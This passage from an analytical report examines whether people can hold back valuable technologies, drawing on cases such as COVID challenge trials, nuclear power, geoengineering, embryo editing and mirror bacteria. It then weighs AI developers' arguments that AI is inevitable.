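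Concorde is still a problem for the claim that competition forces adoption, because the technology worked and most competitors did not adopt it. But we can't learn from it whether people can resist competitive pressure, because there was hardly any.

### The AI Impacts project

The research group AI Impacts hopes to learn whether people might decline to build dangerous AI. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, it collects cases where someone might have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The project's criterion is narrower than this report's definition of restraint, because it excludes anyone who held back to protect themselves.

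Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher there, has studied three cases in detail. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what each refusal cost:

| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | International bodies, large countries | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
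| Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Drug companies, ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives |

These large sums mostly measure what the world lost, but the rule depends on what the decision-makers would have gained. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws several lessons from the three cases. Social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them. Scientists have unusual influence while a technology is young. Preventing people from using a technology can slow its development, at least by keeping its costs from falling. But he thinks uncertainty about who could have captured the value is the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

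A few well-documented cases can refute the claim that restraint is impossible, but they can't show how common restraint is or how often it works. AI Impacts found its candidates by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, which turns up famous controversies. Its list of cases it has not yet investigated includes airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. A search like this misses refusals that left no record, such as when an engineer dislikes an idea of their own and tells nobody about it. It also favours refusals that lasted, because people looking for examples of restraint don't look at products already on sale. The first bias makes restraint look rarer than it is, the second makes it look more successful, and nobody knows which is larger. As with Ogburn and Thomas's 148 multiple discoveries, we don't know how many cases the list was drawn from.

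### Challenge trials and the price of two months

In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. This takes less time and far fewer people than an ordinary trial, in which researchers wait for volunteers to catch the disease. Researchers have run challenge trials for malaria, influenza, cholera and other diseases. But during the COVID-19 pandemic, they didn't deliberately infect any volunteers until after regulators had approved several vaccines, even though 38,000 people in 166 countries had offered to take part.

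AI Impacts (2023) estimated the losses caused by this caution. It started from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the United States lost $10–22 trillion and 1.1–1.4 million lives to the pandemic. AI Impacts thought challenge trials could have saved two months. If the losses are spread evenly over 25 months, two months account for $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 90,000–110,000 lives. To estimate losses for the whole world, it multiplied the money by four and the deaths by six.

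The estimate of lives saved depends heavily on the method. AI Impacts' second method compares the first year of the pandemic, when 540,000 Americans died, with the second, when most people could get a vaccine and 430,000 died. That is roughly 10,000 fewer deaths a month, so a vaccine two months earlier would have saved about 20,000 lives, around a fifth of the first estimate. The first method assumes an earlier vaccine would have removed two whole months of the pandemic, but vaccines only made the later months less deadly. AI Impacts thinks both figures are probably too low, partly because the vaccine became widely available just after the worst months.

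The two months are the weakest part of the calculation because they assume that researchers had finished preparing by July 2020. Before a challenge trial, researchers have to grow the virus to medical standards, find a safe dose and set up isolation wards. AI Impacts reports that this typically takes at least 12 to 18 months and could take as little as eight. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. Eight months of preparation would have lasted until September, and a two-month trial until November. Pfizer announced the results of its ordinary trial on 9 November. On these figures, a challenge trial prepared from scratch would have saved almost no time.

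Other estimates are more favourable. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study which found that challenge trials could have brought approval forward by one to eight months and saved between 720,000 and 5,760,000 years of life. Both figures equal 720,000 years of life per month, so the range comes entirely from uncertainty about the time saved. Critics reply that challenge trials weren't needed. In Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, Kirsten Lyke, an infectious disease specialist, says that American researchers were able to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine. A challenge study published in 2022 had 36 volunteers, all young and healthy, and results from such a group can't show how well a vaccine protects old people.

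The companies would have gained far less than the world. AI Impacts thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit by selling a vaccine two months earlier, but Korzekwa doubts even that, because demand for vaccines was not changing very quickly. The ethics boards that review medical research would have gained nothing. A board may become notorious if someone dies in a trial it approved, but few people will thank it for approving one that saves thousands. The companies therefore needed approval from boards that had good reason to be cautious. This arrangement can hold back a technology without anyone having to resist a temptation.

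### The recombinant DNA pause

In 1974, scientists themselves held back some research on moving genes between species. The year before, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had inserted foreign genes into bacteria, which copied the genes as they multiplied. Some biologists worried that a common gut bacterium might acquire a gene that made it dangerous and then escape from a laboratory.

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One added genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to bacteria that didn't have them, and the other put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. As far as anyone knows, they all complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that depended on the risk. For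 riskier experiments, these included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In 1976 the American government turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded. It began to relax them a few years later, when no accidents had happened and most biologists had concluded that the danger was smaller than they had feared.

The experiments were feasible. Many laboratories could have done them, and the first to succeed could have become famous, so not doing them was restraint. Nobody is known to have broken the pause. But it lasted only about seven months and covered a small part of the field, and everyone expected the meeting to review it. A scientist loses little by waiting seven months if rivals wait too. It was also hard to benefit from cheating, because a biologist who wanted credit for a forbidden experiment would have had to publish it.

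### Nuclear power

Countries with similar wealth and engineering ability have made very different decisions about nuclear power. The nuclear instalment of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) compares four of them. France responded to the 1973 oil crisis by building reactors and eventually got about 70 per cent of its electricity from them. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster. Italy closed its four reactors by 1990, and 94 per cent of voters in a 2011 referendum rejected a plan to build more. Germany decided to give up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 and closed its last reactors in April 2023. The United States still gets about a fifth of its electricity from nuclear power, but almost all its reactors date from before 1979.

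The American case is the hardest to classify. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts blames safety rules that became stricter and often changed during construction, but isn't sure whether anyone intended them to stop new plants. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton's *New Nuclear Responsibility* describes American hopes for nuclear power as "repeatedly crushed" by delays, cost overruns, and worries about safety and waste. To a power company, an expensive reactor is a bad investment, much like Concorde. But if the expense comes from rules that a government could have written differently, the government may have been exercising restraint.

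AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year by moving a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours, from coal to nuclear power, at a saving of $20 per megawatt-hour. To save that much, it would have to build reactors about as cheaply as South Korea does, at roughly a quarter of the American cost. The reactors would also have to replace all the country's remaining coal power, because coal's share of American electricity fell from 45 per cent in 2010 to 20 per cent in 2022. Natural gas supplied 40 per cent by then, and AI Impacts finds that replacing gas would save almost nothing in direct costs. The rest of the benefit would be cleaner air and a cooler climate, which a power company can't sell.

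Germany is a better example of restraint, because it gave up reactors it had already paid for. AI Impacts cites a study by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, which found that closing half of them cost $1.6 billion a year in extra operating expenses and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and led to about 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. The closures avoided only $0.2 billion a year in accident and waste costs. Germans who opposed nuclear power would dispute those estimates, especially the value placed on a small chance of catastrophe. But on any reasonable estimate, the German government gave up something valuable that it could have kept by doing nothing.

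Holding back a technology can also keep it expensive. Korzekwa points out that reactors became cheaper with experience until about 1970, as solar panels and wind turbines later did. After that, fewer orders meant fewer chances to learn. Suppose costs fall by 20 per cent each time the total capacity ever built doubles. A reactor costs 41 per cent of its original price after four doublings, but still costs 80 per cent if the industry stops after one. Opponents can then correctly object that the technology is too expensive.

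Other countries kept building reactors. China operates dozens and is building more than any other country. The world's reactors produced a record amount of electricity in 2024, though only slightly more than in 2006. The United States may also be returning to nuclear power. *The axis of US decline*, a commentary on its opponents, reports that in May 2026 the chemical company Dow and the reactor developer X-energy passed an environmental review for four advanced reactors in Texas. So it is true that someone, somewhere will build nuclear power, but false that everyone is forced to adopt it. Italy has generated no nuclear power for more than thirty years and is still a rich country, partly because it can buy electricity from its neighbours, including nuclear power from France.

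### Solar geoengineering

The most studied form of solar geoengineering would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight back into space. Volcanoes have shown that this works in principle. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, the world cooled by about 0.5°C for a few years.

The geoengineering instalment of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year more than it gains from its existing climate policies, because most of the benefit would go to everyone else. A coastal city could protect itself just as cheaply with sea walls, and an oil company might lose customers if it tried geoengineering. The $10 billion estimate also excludes the effects of other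 governments' responses. A government that cooled the planet alone would risk being blamed for the droughts and failed harvests that followed.

The technology isn't clearly feasible, either. No existing aircraft can carry large loads high enough, though engineers think they could design one. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, writes that six decades after the first papers, nobody can say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly. This is partly because testing has been held back. According to AI Impacts, governments won't use the technology because nobody has tested it outdoors, and opponents prevent outdoor tests partly because nobody has shown it to be safe.

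For decades, few scientists were willing to discuss geoengineering, and before 2006 they published only one or two papers a year on it. That year Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, published an article arguing that the idea deserved serious research, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Field tests remained difficult because most climate scientists were opposed, public funders followed their advice, and local campaigners could concentrate on one experiment at a time. Marcus reports in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun* that indigenous Saami people were among the opponents of a test in Sweden that its organisers abandoned in 2021. In 2024, officials in Alameda, California, stopped another project in which researchers were spraying sea salt from an old aircraft carrier.

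Some private companies have gone ahead without waiting for the scientists. In April 2022 the Californian start-up Make Sunsets began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico, which responded by banning the practice. According to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, the company says it has released 213 balloons and sells "cooling credits" for them, but the amounts are too small to affect the climate measurably. The same article counts two small outdoor releases by researchers since 2008, in Russia and Britain. Whether any of this counts as solar geoengineering depends on the definition, since people have put reflective particles in the sky but have not deliberately cooled the Earth.

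Stardust Solutions, which three physicists founded in 2023, is a more serious venture. It raised $60 million in October 2025, after raising $15 million earlier, and according to SRM360, a website about sunlight reflection, it aims to be able to deploy its particles by the end of the decade. Its first outdoor tests, planned for as early as April 2026, would draw stratospheric air into modified jets and mix it with the particles on board, so that almost no particles escaped. Stardust's chief executive says in Heatmap News' *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* that the company will not deploy anything until governments authorise it. But its investors will profit only if a government eventually authorises deployment. The parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have asked countries not to carry out large-scale geoengineering, but according to IO+'s *Serious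 concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026), this does not explicitly prohibit small commercial research.

The professional taboo has weakened further since then. In October 2026, more than 250 people from six continents met in Reykjavik to discuss deliberate intervention in the climate. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for such work, as Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) notes. In the meantime, the world had lost any realistic chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, which makes the technology more attractive. Lazard (2026) argues in *Planetary Power* that states and companies also increasingly treat geoengineering as a source of strategic advantage.

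Still, nobody has deployed solar geoengineering. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports that rogue actors are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. If so, the unilateralist's curse is weaker here than in Bostrom and colleagues' example of 20 nations that could each act alone. A programme would also have to keep aircraft flying for years in view of other governments, so one reckless decision would not be enough to sustain it.

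### Heritable human gene editing

Scientists learned in 2012 how to cut DNA precisely with CRISPR, and within a few years many laboratories could use it to edit genes in human embryos. An edit made at that stage ends up in most or all of the child's cells, and the child can pass it on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had dealt with the safety questions and there was broad public agreement.

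In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose CCR5 gene he had altered when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Scientists condemned him almost unanimously, because the edits didn't match the natural mutation he was trying to imitate and because a standard laboratory procedure could already keep the fathers' HIV from the children. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan.

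This is a good example of "someone, somewhere". Many people could use the tool and nearly all of them declined, but six years after it appeared, one man went ahead. He had worked largely in secret, and a fertility clinic that edits embryos looks like any other fertility clinic. The norm against doing this did not stop him, but it may have prevented wider adoption. Nobody is publicly known to have produced another edited child since. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and that none explicitly permitted them. In the United States, Congress has barred the drug regulator since 2015 from considering any application for a trial.

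The gain to parents has also been modest, because couples who carry a serious genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Editing would be valuable mainly to the few couples who can't produce a healthy embryo, or to people who want to give a child advantages that neither parent's genes provide. The market for such advantages could be very large, if the science ever allows them.

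Investors have begun to take an interest in editing embryos to prevent disease. In 2025 two American start-ups, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics, announced that they would work towards it. Preventive raised about $30 million from backers including the OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and the Coinbase chief executive Brian Armstrong. Both companies said they would do research first, and Preventive promised not to proceed unless it could show the technique was safe. In May of that year, three professional bodies in gene and cell therapy had called for a ten-year international moratorium. American law currently makes a trial impossible, but a company can do privately funded research in the United States and, if the results are good, look for a more permissive country in which to run a trial.

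### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things almost always use only one of them. A mirror-image bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating one and published a supporting 299-page technical report. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without much resistance. Most of the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria would probably not attack it either.

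According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several members of the group had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal but changed their minds after examining the evidence. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded projects, some as recently as 2019.

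By the test above, this is not yet a case of restraint. Nobody knows how to make a mirror bacterium, and Ireland cites expert estimates that it will take another 10 to 30 years. There is also little to gain from making one. Mirror-image molecules make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make those without a living mirror cell. It is easier to give up something that is not yet possible and has little use than to close a working power station. For that reason, the scientists spoke out early, before anyone's company or career depended on the work.

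The response to mirror organisms has been quick by the standards of international science. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that the skills needed to create them were spreading and recommended a global forum on the subject. UNESCO's bioethics committee called for a worldwide moratorium, and in July the United States barred federal funding for creating them. But no treaty forbids the work, and most of these measures don't affect private funding.

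Scientists disagree about how early to stop research that could lead to mirror bacteria. Work on mirror enzymes and ordinary artificial cells is useful in itself, but it also brings a mirror bacterium closer. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a cell-like system from non-living chemicals that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Banning only the final step would hold back little useful research, but if every earlier step is allowed, the final step will eventually be easy enough for many people to take. The danger is also uncertain, and nobody can safely make a mirror bacterium to measure it. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, notes that British scientific advisers think the same reversal that hides a mirror bacterium from the immune system could make it worse at infecting cells.

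### Are these only delays?

Defenders of the rule can reply that all of these are delays. Biologists resumed their experiments within a year, America is planning reactors again, investors are paying for geoengineering, and He Jiankui didn't wait. Perhaps the remaining refusals will end too.

This reply can't be refuted as a defence of the claim that the technology will eventually be developed, for the reason Popper gave. But it gives up the claim that development will come early, and a delay can have large effects. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody builds a dangerous technology, and that norms and laws reduce this to 1 per cent. Somebody will almost certainly build it in the end either way, but the time until there is an even chance that it exists rises from about 14 years to about 69. If a defence against it takes 30 years to develop, the chance that the technology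 is built first falls from 79 to 26 per cent. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is meant to exploit this kind of difference.

A delay can also affect who builds the technology. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria, but the rules that followed the recombinant DNA pause required the most secure kind of laboratory for work with human DNA. The group used one at Porton Down, a military research centre in Britain, but failed because its samples were contaminated. Meanwhile, the young company Genentech and its partners were assembling the gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules didn't cover, and they succeeded first. The rules helped determine which team made insulin-producing bacteria and how, though they didn't prevent the bacteria from being made.

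The people who end up building a technology may not be the ones supporters of restraint would have chosen. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that 48 of the 52 reactors on which construction had begun since 2017 were of Chinese or Russian design. Western countries that stopped building reactors thereby lost much of their influence over how other countries build them. Stopping the most open researchers first can also leave the work to people who are less open. In geoengineering, campaigners stopped university experiments whose organisers had published their plans, and a company that has kept its particle largely secret is now among the leaders.

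Some technologies are held back for so long that the demand for them disappears. In the 1960s American engineers seriously considered using nuclear explosives to dig a new canal across Central America. Worries about fallout and the treaty that banned nuclear tests above ground held the project back, and now hardly anyone wants it. A defender of the rule can still say that somebody will do it one day, but shipping companies have no good reason to plan for it.

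### What kept restraint going and what weakened it

The cases differ in several ways that might explain how well restraint held:

| Technology | Who could do it | Could they hide it? | Gain to the decision-maker | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Many laboratories | Yes, but not if they wanted credit | Scientific fame, a few months earlier | Professional norm |
| Nuclear power | Dozens of countries | No | Billions a year in Germany, little in America | Law, regulation, cost |
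| Solar geoengineering | A few large countries | Not at full scale | About $10 billion a year for a large country | Norms, local opposition, lack of tests |
| Heritable gene editing | Many clinics and laboratories | Yes | Fame, a small medical market | Law, professional norms |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Nobody yet | Probably | Almost none | Difficulty, norms, limits on funding |

A technology seems easier to hold back when few actors can build it. Only a few countries could cool the planet, and none has done so, but hundreds of laboratories could have tried to edit a baby's genes, and He Jiankui did. Visibility also helps, since a government can't build a power station secretly and protesters can find it. But the biologists of 1974 kept to their pause even though they were numerous and could have worked unseen. They needed to publish to benefit from their work, and He revealed his for the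 same reason. A norm among scientists is therefore strongest where the reward is the respect of other scientists, and much weaker for a company that can profit from a secret.

Norms seem to restrain people more when law backs them. The 2015 declaration on embryo editing carried no penalties, and He Jiankui broke it less than three years later. His prison sentence may have deterred imitators more than the criticism did, but this is uncertain because the two came a year apart and there were few likely imitators. Rules attached to public money cover universities well while a technology is young and only universities want it, but they lose much of their force when investors arrive, as they have in geoengineering and embryo editing.

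Restraint also weakened when the reasons for it changed. Biologists relaxed their rules because nothing had gone wrong. In geoengineering, one respected scientist made the subject acceptable, and worsening climate forecasts weakened the restraint further. Not all of these changes were failures. If the original fear was exaggerated, people ought to stop holding back, and it would be hard to persuade anyone to adopt a restraint that could never end.

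Nobody can say how much each of these conditions contributed, because there are so few cases and several conditions were usually present together. In nearly all the cases, though, the people who held back gave up modest gains compared with the technology's value to the world. Germany gave up the most in cash, a few billion dollars a year in an economy of about four trillion. The cases are therefore weak evidence of how a firm would behave if it could keep hundreds of billions of dollars from a technology. Korzekwa expects companies to find it easier to capture the value of AI than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. He adds that inspectors can recognise a reactor under construction, but may have trouble telling a data centre that is training a powerful AI from one that is updating a search engine.

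## The inevitability argument among AI developers

AI developers stand to gain far more from their technology than a laboratory could have gained from editing embryos, and several of them believe it could cause a catastrophe. They have often used a version of the rule to explain why they build it anyway. They say AI is coming whatever anyone does, so careful people should be among the first to build it.

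### Altman's email to Musk

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" with about 50 of the best researchers, who would earn start-up-style pay while a nonprofit held the technology for the world. He also promised to support regulation aggressively. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and they announced OpenAI that December. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the email, which became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against Altman.

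Altman took it as settled that AI would be built, but not who would build it first. Those beliefs are consistent, since many people can be close to building something when only one of them will be first. But he didn't mention that a new, well-funded laboratory might make AI arrive sooner, or that it would give Google a reason to hurry.

The founders soon had similar worries about each other. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create such a dictatorship, but they thought the control Musk was demanding would allow Musk to create one too. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic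 in 2021, and Musk founded another competitor, xAI, in 2023. The plan to stop Google from building AGI first had led, directly or indirectly, to three more companies trying to build it. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, adding teams usually increases the danger.

Altman repeated the idea in 2019, telling the New York Times that "Technology happens because it is possible." He was deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos. The journalist Garrison Lovely opens his Guardian column *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) with this remark and argues against it in the rest of the piece.

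### Anthropic's case for working at the frontier

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a more detailed argument. The company thought AI might have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, perhaps starting within a decade, and that nobody knew how to make very powerful systems behave reliably. It wanted to do safety research on the most capable models because the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, because some safety techniques work only on large models, and because, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on them are likely to prove it. Anthropic admitted that this involved a difficult trade-off, because its research might speed up a dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave careful researchers studying systems far less capable than the best ones.

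This argument depends on the rule, because nobody would need to study the dangers of near-human systems if nobody built any. Anthropic makes this condition explicit in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave. Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" and says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It adds that commercial success is central to its mission because it pays for research and gives the company influence over policy and industry norms. A company that reasons this way has to keep up with its competitors, which makes it more likely that powerful AI is coming regardless.

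Anthropic did hold back once before anything had gone wrong. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which became very popular, and by March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed. The episode fits Friedman's rule almost exactly. Holding back delayed Anthropic's own product by most of a year, but it delayed the arrival of a capable public chatbot by about half a year at most, because a competitor then supplied one.

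AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the harsher charge that the people who have warned most loudly about AI's existential risks have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. It is hard to say how much difference any one company made. Google had built conversational models before ChatGPT but had not released them to the public, so the technology would probably have come out fairly soon without OpenAI, but the rush of investment that followed ChatGPT might have come much later.

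### Mechanize's essay

Altman and Anthropic both say they would like AI to arrive safely, and use the rule to explain why they take part in developing it. Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025, wants to automate the whole economy and uses the rule to argue against holding back at all. It sells AI companies simulated workplaces for training software agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

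In "The future of AI is already written", Barnett and colleagues consider whether a company like theirs should build agents that take over entire jobs or tools that help people do their jobs. They call this a false choice, because agents will be so useful that somebody will inevitably build them. They conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or "wait for others to initiate it in our absence", which is close to Friedman's "by you or to you". Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but can't stop it from reaching the bottom.

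The fullest reply is Luke Drago's essay *Technocalvinism*, published by the Cosmos Institute. He named the view after John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved and who damned, because he thinks the view leaves people blameless for what they build. Each side has a company that would benefit if engineers believed its founders, though this doesn't make either argument wrong. Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI that works on behalf of individual users, and the Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs.

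### The order of invention

The first premise of the Mechanize essay is that people discover the order of technologies rather than choose it. Nobody could invent the telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. Barnett and colleagues add that once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines within weeks of each other in 1937. For AI, they infer from the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

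Lovely, in The Guardian, gives an example as evidence against inevitability. The computing power to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, had existed for more than a decade before anyone used it that way, because people didn't know whether it was worth doing.

These two examples are compatible. By 2020 developers had good evidence that larger language models worked better, so they were waiting mainly for chips and money. Before that, they had enough chips for a smaller model but no strong reason to build one. An invention will nearly always follow quickly after its "necessary conditions" are met if those include somebody's conviction that it is worth the expense, because the slowest step is then counted as a condition. But if the conditions are only parts and scientific knowledge, GPT-2 came ten years after they were met.

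Drago accepts that technologies depend on earlier ones but points out that this leaves much of the order open. People can develop better shields without first developing better arrows, and defences against computer attacks before the attacks. He also argues that AI's history could have gone differently. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and many of its employees didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago thinks that these decisions brought general AI decades closer. His evidence is that experts now expect it much sooner than they did in 2020, but this shows only that experts were surprised, not what would have happened if Google or OpenAI had chosen differently.

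Both sides of the inevitability argument can cite movable type. Printers in China used it some four centuries before Gutenberg, which supports the view that different societies arrive at the same inventions. But roughly the same invention had very different consequences in Europe, where it was much more useful because printers needed a few dozen letters instead of the thousands of characters that written Chinese requires.

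Mechanize's wording allows for all this, since its founders claim only that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order". A historian might consider the order roughly the same whether a defence arrived ten years before the matching attack or ten years after it, but the difference could determine whether people living through those years survive. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development requires only that much freedom to change when technologies arrive.

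### Technologies without substitutes

Barnett and colleagues address the objection that people have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They reply that nuclear power is easy to restrain because coal, gas and dams provide electricity almost as cheaply. They argue that the true test is a technology that nothing else can replace, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to stop them. They concede that cloning seems to be a real counterexample, but argue that a country that cloned people would wait decades for any competitive benefit, and that cloning has been feasible for only about one generation. They conclude that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

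This is a much better claim than "whatever can be done will be done". It also fits the historical cases fairly well, because in nearly all of them the people who held back gave up only modest gains. Drago objects that it can't be refuted, since Mechanize can look at any technology that people declined to build and decide that it must not have offered a decisive advantage. That is a fair complaint if somebody judges the advantage afterwards, but it wouldn't apply if they listed the decisive technologies in advance, with a date by which they expected each one.

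Nuclear weapons are close to such a test, because many people in the 1960s thought them decisive and expected every country able to build them to do so. Lovely notes in The Guardian that governments abandoned most of the world's roughly three dozen nuclear weapons programmes, and that the number of warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent since 1986. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. The claim that a technology will eventually be developed is therefore true of nuclear weapons, but the claim that countries will be forced to adopt it is false for most of those that considered them.

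Mechanize could answer that some of these countries, such as West Germany, had a substitute because the United States had promised to defend them. That is a good point, but it uses "substitute" to mean an agreement rather than another machine. If a promise of protection can make an overwhelmingly powerful weapon unnecessary, governments can sometimes negotiate a substitute.

Lovely also quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who is unsure when, "or possibly even if", anyone would have built an atomic bomb if the United States had not done so during the Second World War. His doubt about the timing is reasonable, since few countries could have afforded such a project in wartime. It is harder to accept that the bomb might never have been built, because British scientists had concluded by 1941 that it was possible, and the Soviet Union began its own programme during the war, although its spies'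 reports about the Western effort encouraged it.

Mechanize's other cases are weaker as guides to AI. In the 1990s the American government tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, but gave up within about five years as the software spread over the internet. Anyone could copy an encryption program and run it on an ordinary computer, but Lovely points out that training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips from an industry with very few suppliers. He suggests that governments could regulate only companies able to spend more than $100 million on training a single model. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computing power, so a fixed limit would cover less over time. A government would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would bring more companies under regulation.

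People can also develop a substitute on purpose. Drago's example is renewable energy, which for decades cost too much to compete with coal. Governments subsidised it because they disliked the effects of burning coal, manufacturers learned to make it more cheaply, and it can now compete on price. Energy is the field where Mechanize concedes that people have a choice, but Drago argues that they had less choice before governments subsidised renewables.

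### Agents and tools

Mechanize's third premise is that agents which replace workers will outcompete tools which help them. Barnett and colleagues use cleaning as an example. Someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, so their time limits how many rooms they can clean, but a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Barnett and colleagues accept that AI will mostly assist people at first, because its abilities are limited. But they expect full replacement to win in nearly every job, and they expect any nation that refuses it to fall far behind.

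Drago answers that tools could stay competitive for a long time. More individuals want to buy tools than companies want to buy replacements for their staff, so toolmakers would learn from more customers and improve faster, as solar manufacturers did. But he worries that if too many people lose their incomes, they will no longer be able to buy the tools, and nobody will pay to improve them. He admits he can't guarantee success.

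Chess offers a little evidence for Mechanize's view. For some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone. As programs improved, the person contributed less and less, and now usually adds nothing. But most work, unlike chess, has no fixed rules or clear winner, and someone has to answer for mistakes.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, rely on this difference in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They doubt that firms will have to hand work to AI just because it could do the work more cheaply. Adoption depends on how fast organisations can change, and they have changed slowly even for very useful technologies. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange the building and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share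 of people's work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking it. Their claim is about adoption rather than what models can do in tests, so better models alone can't refute it.

They also argue that competition can favour caution. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, expanded quickly while trying to catch up with its rival Waymo. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later. Waymo had moved more slowly and is still operating. But regulators and customers could see what Cruise's car had done, and it is harder for them to see a fault in a model that a company uses only internally.

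### If AI is inevitable, why hire?

Critics of Mechanize often ask why its founders need to persuade anybody if they think the outcome is inevitable. Drago compares the founders to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet calling for one. Lovely asks a similar question in The Guardian.

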